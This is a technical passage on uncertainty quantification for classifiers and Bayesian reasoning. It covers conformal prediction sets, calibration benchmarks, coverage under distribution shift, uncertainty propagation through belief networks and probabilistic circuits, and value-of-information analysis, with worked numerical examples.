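A different approach is to report a prediction set, a list of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Split conformal prediction does this for any classifier. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Train the classifier, and keep aside 99 labelled cases that it has never seen.
2. Score each of the 99 cases as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means that the classifier gave the right answer little probability.
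3. Sort the scores. Since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new input, list every class that would score 0.85 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new image 0.70 for truck, 0.20 for tank and 0.10 for tractor, the set contains truck and tank. If it gives 0.97 for truck, the set contains only truck.

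Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why this works. Adding the new case's score to the 99 makes 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true class. This holds even if the classifier is bad, but the sets will then be large.

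The guarantee is exact but narrow. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with 99 fresh calibration cases and one new case, at least 90% of the sets would contain the truth. Several things that people tend to read into it do not follow:

- **It is not a promise about one calibration set.** With a particular 99 cases, the long-run coverage could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. With 999 cases, the range shrinks to about 88% to 92%.
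- **It is not a promise about one case.** If 80% of cases are easy and their sets are right 97.5% of the time, the hard cases can have a coverage of only 60% and the average is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless call these sets "personalized", and that coverage for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.
- **It is not a promise about one class or group.** A builder can aim for 90% coverage in each of several named groups, but this takes more labelled data.
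- **It lapses when conditions change,** because the new cases are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

The gap between average and individual coverage occurs in practice. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed ordinary photographs with 10% corrupted ones. Every method met the 90% target on average, but the standard prediction sets fell below it on the images where the classifier was least reliable.

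Like the base-rate forecaster, a conformal predictor can meet its guarantee without looking at the input. To meet a 90% guarantee, it could list every class nine times out of ten and no classes the tenth time. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a builder should also compare the size of the prediction sets, especially whether they grow on difficult cases.

### The regret benchmark

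These checks all assess the total uncertainty in an answer without isolating the epistemic part, which matters most under the 2018 definition. Paplhám and colleagues tried to measure that part directly, using regret.

Regret is the model's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction, the one someone would make if they knew the true class probabilities. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 0.9, and the model gives 0.55. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the regret is zero, because "cat" is still the best answer. The regret is 0.245 under squared error and 0.42 bits under logarithmic loss.

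Regret can order cases quite differently from total uncertainty. Take two images on which a classifier is about equally torn between cat and dog:

| | True probability of cat | Model's probability | Unavoidable loss (bits) | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear image of a cat | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.86 |

A system should drop the ambiguous image first if the goal is to avoid errors, but it should pick the clear image if the goal is to find gaps in what the model has learned, because a better model would have gotten that image right.

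The benchmark uses the share of people who chose a class as that class's true probability. The main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs with about fifty labels each. The other data cover subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species, and include faces whose ages many people guessed.

Paplhám and colleagues ran fourteen methods on four tasks: spotting unfamiliar images, choosing which images to label next (active learning), dropping likely errors (selective prediction), and finding the inputs with the most regret. The table ranks six of them on CIFAR-10H, where the unfamiliar images are photographs of other kinds of object. The rankings use each method's epistemic estimate and, for the last two tasks, logarithmic loss.

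| Method | Unfamiliar images | Choosing labels | Dropping errors | Finding regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU (density-based) | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| SNGP (distance-based) | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of unfamiliar photographs, and 0.04 when the unfamiliar images were very different, such as house numbers and textures. Its correlation with the active learning ranking was also 0.18. Chance differences between training runs don't explain these low correlations, because regret rankings from separate runs agreed at 0.93. On five of the specialist image sets, where the rankings were stable, the median correlations were 0.21 with detection and −0.06 with active learning.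 On the faces, the correlations were higher with detection (0.64 and 0.47) but not with active learning (−0.08).

The evidential network's first place does not rehabilitate the method, because the score measures only how well a method orders its own regret, after adjusting for how much regret there is. Without that adjustment, the evidential network came last, with about six times the ensemble's figure. Its accuracy was also lower, at 90% against the ensemble's 96%. Under squared error, its rank for finding regret fell from 1st to 13th.

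### Why the tasks disagree

The disagreement would remain even if every method were perfect, because each task has a different ideal score:

- For dropping likely errors, it is the total expected loss on the input, unavoidable part included.
- For finding regret, it is the regret alone.
- For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is how common an input is among the unfamiliar ones divided by how common it is in training. The labels play no role.
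- For active learning, it is how much one more label would reduce the retrained model's error across all inputs. An input with huge regret that almost never occurs is a poor choice.

Paplhám and colleagues built a small curve-fitting problem with no unknowns, so they could calculate the ideal scores exactly. Each score selected 20% of the inputs. The inputs selected for dropping errors and those selected for finding regret overlapped by only 26% of their combined area, and no pair of tasks overlapped by more than 35%. In the real image sets, choosing labels by the true regret often did no better than choosing at random.

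Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that no single uncertainty measure suits every task. They found that a system that drops doubtful cases should measure uncertainty with the same loss used to score its mistakes. Mutual information worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and a measure that counts only disagreement about the top class worked best for active learning.

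Two tasks in the benchmark, dropping errors and finding regret, did produce almost the same ranking of methods, with correlations of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on the faces. This seems to be a property of the data, since on most of the sets the images with the highest total loss also had the most regret. The link weakened when the networks were trained on every annotator's labels instead of one label per image, and on one set of tree photographs the correlation between the two rankings was just 0.25.

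This also weakens a criticism from the debate over definitions, that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates often rank cases almost identically. On CIFAR-10H, the true components themselves have a correlation of 0.87, as far as can be determined from the fifty labels, so a high correlation between the estimates may be accurate.

The benchmark has limits. Disagreement among fifty people measures how ambiguous a small photograph looks, which is not quite the same as the probability that it shows a cat. The benchmark used one network design and three to five training runs for each data set. Most teams can't calculate regret for their own data because it requires repeated labels for each example.

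### Checking the second-order claim

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test, called epistemic calibration, of whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is right. The test groups inputs for which an ensemble gives the same spread of predictions, then checks whether the variance of those predictions equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency.

Suppose the two networks in an ensemble give a group of inputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 of being positive. The mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.01. If 70% of the inputs are positive, the average squared distance between the predictions and the actual rate is also 0.01, so the ensemble passes. If only 50% are positive, the average squared distance is 0.05, and the ensemble fails because its variance is too small.

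The test is stricter than ordinary calibration because it would catch an ensemble whose average is right overall but wrong whenever its members disagree. But it can't establish that the amount of disagreement is right. Two networks that gave 0.5 and 0.9 would pass as well, with a variance four times as large, and so would two that both gave 0.7. The variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving only the squared error of the mean. Relatedly, Hoarau proves that when a predictor passes, its spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

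In Hoarau's experiments, the results depended heavily on how well the model suited the problem. Bayesian logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries, was almost perfect on an artificial problem with a straight boundary but among the worst methods on photographs, where dropout did well.

Two labels per case would reveal much more than one. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) builds a check on this idea. Imagine a group of cases that all get a probability of 0.5:

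- If every case really is a coin toss, two independent labels will both be "yes" about 25% of the time.
- If half the cases are certainly "yes" and half certainly "no", both labels will be "yes" 50% of the time.

Subtracting 0.25, the square of the overall frequency, gives the variance of the true probabilities within the group, which is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The builder can compare this with the variance the model reported. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach to more labels per case and argues that, without them, existing second-order methods have various shortcomings.

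A hospital can get a second label for a scan by asking two radiologists to read it independently, but this measures variation in the readings rather than in disease. For a convoy that travels a route once, nobody can observe a second outcome for the same morning.

### Correcting both kinds at once

An ensemble can be too cautious where data are plentiful and too confident where they are scarce. Correcting one of these problems with a single temperature makes the other worse. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses two constants instead. The first divides every network's raw scores, like an ordinary temperature. The second stretches or shrinks the distance between each network's scores and the ensemble's average, so it has a large effect only where the networks disagree. The builder tries many pairs of constants and keeps the one that gives the highest probability to the true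 labels of held-out cases.

On text classification, this correction reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing corrections, and made prediction sets up to 20% smaller at the same coverage. On most data sets, five corrected networks did better than fifty with an ordinary temperature. For ensembles of fifty, the epistemic estimate fell, as it should, on all six text collections when the training data grew tenfold, and the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend.

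The method takes only a few minutes of computing, so a team that already has an ensemble has little reason not to try it. However, its constants are fitted to familiar held-out cases with one label each. A good fit on these cases means better probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the adjustment is right for inputs very different from all of them.

### When conditions change

All the corrections described so far are fitted on a held-out set, so they can fail on data that differ from it. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and then added heavy simulated cloud. On the cloudy images, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped somewhat, and replacing the last layer with a distance-based Gaussian-process layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. Hekler and colleagues found that corrections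 fitted after training worked for mild changes in photographs but could make the probabilities worse than no correction when the changes were severe.

Prediction sets can fail more severely when the data change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on data similar to their training data, but coverage for all five was between 21% and 25% on a second group of patients. Picking one of the two possible answers at random would have achieved 50%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resamples a test set to show that even a change in how common each class is can break the coverage guarantee.

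The loss of coverage under distribution shift is hard to predict. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, set their thresholds on cases from the following six months, and tested them on later cases. All eight tasks went through the same upheaval, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of the test results was barely correlated with the loss of coverage (correlations of 0.19 or less).

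Lee found that a model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor. In the worst-hit task, predicting the payment terms of a sale, one input accounted for 54% of total feature importance. But another task had 43% and lost practically nothing, and the pattern held for one family of tree-based models but not for neural networks, so heavy reliance on one input is only a useful hint about where to look.

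The broadest evidence on what improves calibration comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as a different scanner, hospital or laboratory stain. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were among the most reliable improvements. Correcting each network before averaging worked best for ensembles. For a single network, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set. Better calibration under changed conditions often came with slightly worse calibration on familiar data.

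The most dependable way to correct prediction sets in a new setting is to recalibrate them with fresh labels from that setting. This restores the coverage guarantee there for as long as conditions stay the same. At 90% coverage, recalibration needs at least nine labeled cases, because with fewer the threshold is infinite and every set includes every possible answer. The threshold is still very unstable with nine, so that number is only a stopgap while a team collects more. Lee found that continuously adjusting the threshold can also recover average coverage, but the sets become much less informative when the change is severe.

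### Signs of a bad estimate

Some faults are visible without any special data:

- The error rate stays flat, or rises, as the most doubtful cases are dropped.
- The epistemic figure hardly moves when the team retrains on a tenth of the data. Shen and colleagues found this in evidential networks.
- Average uncertainty per class merely reproduces the error rate per class, as Davies and colleagues found.
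- Average coverage is on target, but one class or site is far below it.
- Predictions become more certain on new data while accuracy falls. This happened in the worst of Lee's tasks.

### A minimum set of tests

Before anyone relies on the estimates, a team should be able to show results from at least these tests. It needs labelled cases that it hasn't used to train the model or to fit a temperature or threshold, preferably several hundred from the place where the system will be used.

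1. Make a calibration table with the number of cases in each bin, and compare the Brier score with that of a base-rate forecaster.
2. Find the error rate after dropping as many cases as people can actually review. Compare it with the result of dropping the cases with the lowest softmax scores, which cost nothing to compute. If the new estimate does no better, it isn't worth its price for this purpose.
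3. Collect unfamiliar inputs of the kind that users will probably meet, and work out how many alarms would be false at a realistic frequency.
4. If the system gives prediction sets, measure their coverage and size for each class and for any group in which mistakes are costly.
5. Retrain on a fraction of the data and check that the epistemic estimate rises.
6. Repeat the first four tests on data from another site or a later period. This is the test that the kidney models failed, and a team that can't get such data should tell users that nobody knows how the estimates behave outside the original setting.

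## Reasoning from uncertain probabilities

Even a well-tested classifier's output for one image is rarely enough to make a decision. The upper layer of Kaplan and colleagues' decision aid uses a Bayesian network to combine that output with other observations. The network's own probabilities often come from only a few dozen past cases, so the calculation has to propagate their uncertainty to the answer.

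### A network learned from forty days

The arrows in a Bayesian network never form a cycle. Each variable has a probability table with one row for every combination of states of its parents, the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a particular combination of states for all the variables.

The smallest useful network has two variables, such as heavy rain and a flooded road, with an arrow from rain to flood. Suppose a town has records for 40 days. The coin formulas turn each count into a beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes.

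| Probability | Record | Beta parameters | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 10 of 40 days | 11, 31 | 0.262 | 0.067 |
| Flood on a day with heavy rain | 8 of 10 days | 9, 3 | 0.750 | 0.120 |
| Flood on any other day | 1 of 30 days | 2, 30 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

An ordinary Bayesian network keeps only one number for each entry, such as the mean. If a driver reports a flood, the probability that it rained heavily is the share of floods that come with heavy rain. Heavy rain and a flood occur together with probability 0.262 × 0.75 = 0.196, and dividing this by the overall flood probability of 0.243 gives 0.81. The result would be the same if the town had 40,000 days of records with the same means.

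In a larger network, a variable may have three yes-or-no parents and therefore eight rows in its probability table. Forty cases then average five per row, and a rare combination of parent values may have none.

### Where the doubt in an answer comes from

Even in a small network, the exact distribution of the answer is usually too hard to compute. The standard shortcut is the delta method, which approximates the answer as a linear function of its inputs near their means. Each input's contribution to the answer's variance is then its own variance times the square of the answer's sensitivity to that input.

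In the flood example, raising the probability of a flood on a day without heavy rain by 0.01 lowers the answer by about 0.025. This sensitivity makes it the most important entry:

- The probability of heavy rain contributes 0.0029 to the variance.
- The probability of a flood after heavy rain contributes 0.0006.
- The probability of a flood without heavy rain contributes 0.0108.

The total variance is 0.0142, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12. Three quarters of the variance comes from an entry based on a single flood, although that entry has the smallest standard deviation of the three. The 2018 definition requires a system to explain the source of its uncertainty, and this breakdown is a simple way to do so. Here it gives a reason to investigate why the road flooded on a dry day.

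A beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a strength of 9.8, of which 2 comes from the prior. The answer from 40 days of records is therefore supported by as much evidence as about eight direct observations would provide.

### Belief propagation with opinions

Larger networks need an organised way to do this calculation, such as belief propagation, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each variable exchanges messages with its neighbours. A parent's message gives the probability of each of the parent's states, given the evidence on the parent's side. A child's message gives the probability of the child's evidence under each state of the receiving variable. In the flood example, the message from flood to rain is the pair 0.75 and 0.0625. Each variable multiplies what it receives from the two directions and rescales the result to sum to one.

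Lance Kaplan and Magdalena Ivanovska adapted this to opinions, first for trees in 2016 and then for a wider class of networks in 2018. In their version, subjective belief propagation, every message is a beta distribution, described by a mean and a strength. A variable prepares a message in four steps:

1. It waits for messages from all its neighbours except the one it is about to send to.
2. It applies Pearl's formulas to the means, which gives the mean of the new message.
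3. It uses the delta method to calculate the variance.
4. It finds the beta distribution with that mean and variance. The strength is P(1 − P)/variance − 1, the coin variance formula rearranged.

Matching a distribution to a mean and variance in this way is called moment matching. The true distribution of a message is generally not a beta distribution, so each step loses some information about its shape. But Kaplan and colleagues report that in simulations the final ranges contained the true probability about as often as they should.

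The 2018 version required every variable to be binary and the network to be singly connected, with at most one path between any two variables if the direction of the arrows is ignored. Singly connected networks still allow several causes of one event. *Belief Propagation in Causal Polytrees (Singly Connected Networks)*, from Pearl's textbook, explains that this matters because people often weigh several independent causes against each other, whereas a tree allows each variable only one cause.

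The second restriction guarantees that messages from different neighbours come from separate parts of the network. If rain can delay a convoy both by flooding the road and by grounding its helicopters, the two causal paths form a loop. Both messages then depend on the same uncertain probability of rain, and treating them as independent gives the wrong variance.

### Networks with loops

*SOLBP* (Hougen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions. Its method starts with neutral messages, updates them all in random order, and repeats the updates until the means almost stop changing. It also allows variables to have any number of states.

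They compared it with a slower method that converts the whole network into a formula of sums and products. On three-node networks without loops, the two methods gave the same means and variances. On a diamond-shaped network with one loop, a few results differed slightly until the researchers made the stopping rule stricter. The hardest test was a 21-node network with several loops, two or three states per variable, and about half the variables observed. The results still followed those of the slower method closely, but with noticeable scatter.

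Belief propagation is not guaranteed to reach the right answer in a network with several loops, and the new method has the same weakness. Its advantage is speed, because the slower method uses a formula of sums and products that can grow exponentially with the network. Hougen and colleagues found their method several times faster on moderately large networks. When it converges to the correct means, its variances should also match the slower method's, because the chain rule implies that any exact method extended with the delta method gives the same variance.

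### ProbLog and probabilistic circuits

Some knowledge fits rules better than tables. ProbLog is a programming language in which the author writes facts with probabilities, such as `0.1::burglary`, and ordinary logical rules. The rules in its standard burglary example are simple:

- The alarm rings if there is a burglary or an earthquake.
- John calls if the alarm rings and John hears it.

Three uncertain facts (burglary, earthquake, and whether John hears the alarm) give eight possible worlds. The probability of a call is the total probability of the worlds where the rules produce a call. Twenty facts would give more than a million worlds, so ProbLog compiles the program into a probabilistic circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts.

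The circuit can multiply only branches that share no variables and add only branches that are mutually exclusive. Burglary (probability 0.1) and earthquake (0.2) can happen together, so the circuit adds "burglary" to "earthquake but no burglary", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 for the alarm. Compilation is hard in the worst case, but once a compact circuit exists, each query takes little computation. Bayesian networks can be compiled the same way.

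Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, replace the single probability at each leaf of the circuit with a beta distribution. They then carry the means to the top of the circuit, along with a covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of quantities varies together. At an addition, the means add, and the variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the branches. At a multiplication, the means multiply, and the delta method gives the variance. A final division turns the results into a conditional probability.

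In an earlier version from 2019, the same four researchers assumed that quantities inside the circuit were independent. These quantities usually aren't independent, even when the leaves are, because the same leaf feeds several branches.

### The burglary example

Suppose John calls. How probable is a burglary? The leaves have these distributions:

| Leaf | Beta parameters | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
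| Burglary | 2, 18 | 0.1 | 0.0043 |
| Earthquake | 2, 8 | 0.2 | 0.0145 |
| John hears the alarm | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.0350 |

The probability of a call is 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. The probability of a burglary and a call is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, because a burglary always sets off the alarm. The probability of a burglary given a call is therefore 0.07/0.196, or 0.357.

To find its variance, let N be the probability of a burglary and a call, D the probability of a call, and R the ratio of their means. The delta method gives:

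variance of N/D ≈ [var(N) + R² var(D) − 2R cov(N, D)] / (mean of D)²

The circuit supplies var(N) = 0.00245, var(D) = 0.00986 and cov(N, D) = 0.00266. The bracket is therefore 0.00245 + 0.00126 − 0.00190 = 0.00181, and dividing by 0.196² gives a variance of 0.047. (The paper prints 0.0528, as does the journal version, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2022), but neither figure follows from the formulas and inputs they give.)

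If we assumed that N and D were independent, the covariance term would vanish and the variance would double to 0.097. The standard deviation would rise from 0.22 to 0.31. The hearing leaf shows why this extra doubt is spurious. Writing b, e and h for the probabilities of burglary, earthquake and hearing, the answer is:

bh / [h(b + e − be)] = b / (b + e − be)

The h cancels because John calls only if the alarm has rung and he has heard it, so once he calls, it no longer matters how good his hearing is. A calculation that assumes independence treats the h in the numerator and the h in the denominator as separate unknowns, which adds 0.018 to the variance. Treating b the same way adds another 0.031.

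This affects which data a builder would collect next. The hearing leaf has the largest variance of the three, so a builder who looked only at the leaves might test John's hearing, which would not reduce the uncertainty about a burglary. Of the correct variance, 0.028 comes from the burglary leaf and 0.019 from the earthquake leaf, so the useful data are records of past burglaries and earthquakes.

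The straight-line approximation also introduces some error. Integrating over the beta distributions without it gives a mean of 0.379 and a variance of 0.045, so the circuit method's probability is about 0.02 too low and its variance is slightly too high. Both errors are small compared with the standard deviation, which is more than 0.2.

The answer converts to an opinion with 0.10 belief in a burglary, 0.39 belief in no burglary, and 0.52 uncertainty (the sum exceeds one because of rounding). The answer has a strength of 3.9, equivalent to about two observations beyond the prior, although the burglary leaf alone represents 18.

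### Tests against other methods

Cerutti and colleagues tested their method on simulated problems in which they knew the true probabilities. In each run, they generated 10, 50 or 100 complete observations from the true model, learned the opinions from them, and estimated the probabilities of unobserved variables. They ran each setting 1,000 times, using ten data sets for each of 100 sets of true probabilities.

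The researchers measured how far the answers were from the truth and whether the method's own variance predicted that error. They also checked the confidence bounds directly. For example, ranges meant to contain the true probability 80% of the time should do so in about 80% of cases, and the same should hold at all other levels.

They compared seven approaches on Bayesian networks:

- **The covariance method** is the one in the burglary example.
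- **The independence method** is their version from 2019.
- **Subjective belief propagation** is Kaplan and Ivanovska's method.
- **Monte Carlo sampling** draws a probability for every leaf from its beta distribution, runs the ordinary circuit, and repeats this 100 times.
- **Subjective logic operators** are Jøsang's formulas for adding, multiplying and dividing opinions.
- **Dempster–Shafer belief networks** use an older theory of evidence, which can assign belief to a set of states without dividing it among them.
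- **Credal networks** replace each probability with an interval and find the lowest and highest possible answers. For the burglary, with each interval running from the belief to the belief plus the uncertainty, this gives 0.15 to 0.64.

The table gives results for a nine-variable tree. For each data size, both columns show root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

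| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Predicted | Actual error, 100 observations | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance method | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Subjective belief propagation | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Monte Carlo, 100 samples | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Independence method | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Subjective logic operators | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
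| Dempster–Shafer | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Credal networks | 0.163 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.077 |

The first three methods gave probabilities close to the true values, with accurate estimates of their error. Their confidence bounds contained the true values at close to the intended rates. The independence method gave the same probabilities as the covariance method but overstated their error by 23% with ten observations and by 78% with a hundred, even though the probabilities themselves became more accurate with more data.

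Dempster–Shafer, by contrast, was overconfident, with a predicted error less than half the actual error after 100 observations. The subjective logic operators were also overconfident, and their probabilities were the least accurate. One likely reason is that Jøsang's division formula doesn't apply to every pair of opinions. Where it didn't apply, the program defaulted to complete uncertainty and a probability of one half.

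The covariance method did equally well on a problem that doesn't fit a Bayesian network directly because it contains a cycle. In it, four people may smoke because of stress or because a friend who smokes influences them, and two of them can influence each other. With 100 observations, the method predicted an error of 0.036, and its actual error was 0.035. The independence method predicted 0.071, twice its actual error.

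These tests favoured the methods, because the researchers drew the true probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the methods use as their prior and gave every method the correct structure. Under those conditions, an exact Bayesian calculation would have correct confidence bounds by definition. The results therefore show that the approximations do little harm, but they leave open whether the bounds would hold in a city where the diagram is partly wrong or the probabilities change.

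### What it costs to run

The covariance method goes through the circuit once, while Monte Carlo goes through it once per sample. Cerutti and colleagues report that their method takes modestly more computing time than using single probabilities, and that their prototype was substantially faster than Monte Carlo with 100 samples. Monte Carlo needed more than 200 samples to estimate strengths as accurately.

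Memory is a bigger concern because the covariance matrix, in its simplest form, has a row and a column for every node, so a circuit of 10,000 nodes needs 100 million entries. The program can save memory by discarding a node's entries once it has calculated all the nodes that use them, but the researchers did not work out the best order for doing this.

Monte Carlo is probably the better choice when the network is small and the decision can wait a second. It works with any existing inference program, handles shared leaves automatically, and avoids the straight-line approximation that shifted the burglary answer by 0.02. The covariance method is more useful when a system must answer many queries quickly or run on limited hardware.

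### Records with gaps

All these tests assumed that every variable had been recorded in every past case, but real records have gaps. For example, a town may have years of rainfall data but only a few weeks in which road conditions were also recorded.

The usual algorithm for incomplete data, expectation-maximisation, fills the gaps using its current estimates of the probabilities, re-estimates the probabilities, and repeats. It produces a single value for each probability, without a measure of uncertainty. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, in *Second-Order Learning and Inference using Incomplete Data for Uncertain Bayesian Networks*, worked out the variances and covariances of the probabilities for a network of two binary variables.

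When records have gaps, the table entries are no longer independent. If a record shows a flood but not the weather, heavy rain may be more common than we thought, or the road may flood more easily. Raising one estimate reduces the need to raise the other.

Their formulas also show how much each kind of partial record can help. Applied to the probability of heavy rain given a flood in the forty-day example, they give these limits:

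| Unlimited extra records of | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| Floods only, without the weather | None |
| Rain only, without the road | About 19% |
| Both kinds, but never on the same day | About 38% |
| Rain and road together | 100% |

A town could therefore record floods for a century and learn nothing more about how often they come with heavy rain, unless it also recorded the weather. This illustrates Young's point that more data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty.

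The team tested the calculations on 1,000 simulated networks, each with 20 complete records and up to 100 partial records of each kind. An exact calculation and a faster approximation both produced bounds that contained the true value at about the stated rate. When the researchers ignored the covariances between entries, the bounds became too narrow whenever the data included records like the flood-only ones. In the burglary example, ignoring covariance overstated the uncertainty instead, so the error can go in either direction.

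The exact calculation becomes impractical for large networks, and the team left the extension of the faster calculation for future work. The covariance method for circuits already accepts leaves that depend on each other, but the builder has to supply their covariances. The analysis also assumes that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If people record the weather only when it is bad, the estimates will be wrong however many records there are.

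### Adding a neural network

A neural network can supply the opinion at a leaf of the circuit, connecting the two layers of the decision aid. The circuit processes that opinion exactly like one based on counts, so any error in the network's evidence passes up through the circuit.

Suppose a camera system supplied Beta(20, 180) for the burglary leaf instead of Beta(2, 18). The mean would be right, but the amount of evidence would be ten times too large. The variance of the burglary answer would fall from 0.047 to 0.022, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. The evidential networks described earlier can make this error because their evidence doesn't track the number of training examples. A builder should therefore check and correct a network's outputs before using them in the calculation. Two leaves supplied by the same network may also have correlated errors, so the calculation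 would need a covariance between them, which is hard to estimate.

A circuit can also be the learner itself. *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 review, proposes this as a response to neural networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. A circuit can model the joint distribution of all the variables, and if its structure meets certain conditions, including the two above, it can compute conditional probabilities exactly and efficiently without retraining. But if the circuit has single probabilities at its leaves, its exact answer doesn't reflect uncertainty about those probabilities.

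None of these methods accounts for a mistake in the diagram or the rules. The burglary program treats burglaries and earthquakes as independent, but looters may break into houses after an earthquake. More records would then narrow the beta distributions at the leaves, but the answer would still be wrong. A builder can look for such errors by comparing the model's predictions with new cases, or by running the same query through two or three plausible diagrams. If the answers differ by more than their stated standard deviations, the choice of diagram is the larger source of uncertainty.

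## Choosing an action under uncertainty

A calculation like the burglary example gives the decision-maker a projected probability and a measure of how much evidence supports it. For a single choice, standard decision theory uses only the projected probability, and this is the strongest theoretical objection to uncertainty-aware aids.

### Why the mean can be enough

Utility is a number that says how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of an action, weighted by the probabilities of its outcomes. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability p. Let U be the utility of success and V the utility of failure. Averaging over the second-order distribution gives:

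expected utility = average of [pU + (1 − p)V]

expected utility = PU + (1 − P)V

Here P, the projected probability, is the average of p. The second line follows because the bracket is linear in p, so the result does not depend on the spread of p.

Suppose treatment A has worked for 6 of 10 patients and treatment B for 6,000 of 10,000. Without the uniform prior, the estimated probability of success has a mean of exactly 0.6 for both, but its standard deviation is 0.15 for A and 0.005 for B. If success adds ten years of life and failure adds none, each treatment adds an average of six years. A doctor with only one patient to treat today has no reason to prefer either treatment if the goal is to maximize expected years of life.

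Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives a general argument that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually. First- and second-order probabilities merge into one joint distribution, and an opponent could take money from anyone whose betting odds differed from the average probability. But he observes that second-order probabilities express how willing someone is to change a probability when new evidence arrives, which matters in several common situations.

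### Finding out more first

Suppose the doctor can watch one more patient on treatment A before choosing for the next. If the treatment works, A's projected probability of success rises to 7/11, or 0.636, and the next patient should get A. If it fails, the probability drops to 6/11, or 0.545, and the next patient should get B. The next patient's chance of success is therefore 0.6 × 0.636 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.622, a gain of 2.2 percentage points. Watching one more patient on treatment B instead would barely change B's projected probability, and the gain would be about 0.002 points. Although both treatments start with the same projected probability, another observation of A improves the next patient's chance of success about 900 times as much as another observation of B.

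This gain is the value of information:

value of information = average over the possible findings of [best expected utility after the finding] − best expected utility now

The expected value of information equals the reducible part of the loss in Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure. It can't be negative for someone who maximises expected utility, because they can always ignore the finding, but it may be smaller than the cost of gathering the information. It also can't exceed the value of knowing the answer exactly. Learning treatment A's exact success rate would add 6 points, so no study of A can be worth more than that per patient.

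Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, work through an example with three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million. Adding the expected damage brings the totals to €18.3, €15.8 and €17.1 million, so the middle system is the best choice. They then calculate what it would be worth to know each uncertain quantity exactly:

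| Uncertain quantity | Value of knowing it | Chance that it changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the cheapest system | €459,000 | 36% |
| Typical size of the load | €336,000 | 37% |
| Strength of the middle system | €81,000 | 7% |
| Cost of a failure | €2,000 | 1% |
| Strength of the dearest system | €0 | 0% |

The most valuable thing to study is a system the owner doesn't currently plan to build, because the owner could save €2 million if it turned out stronger than expected. The cost of a failure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation a third of its mean, but it hardly ever affects the decision.

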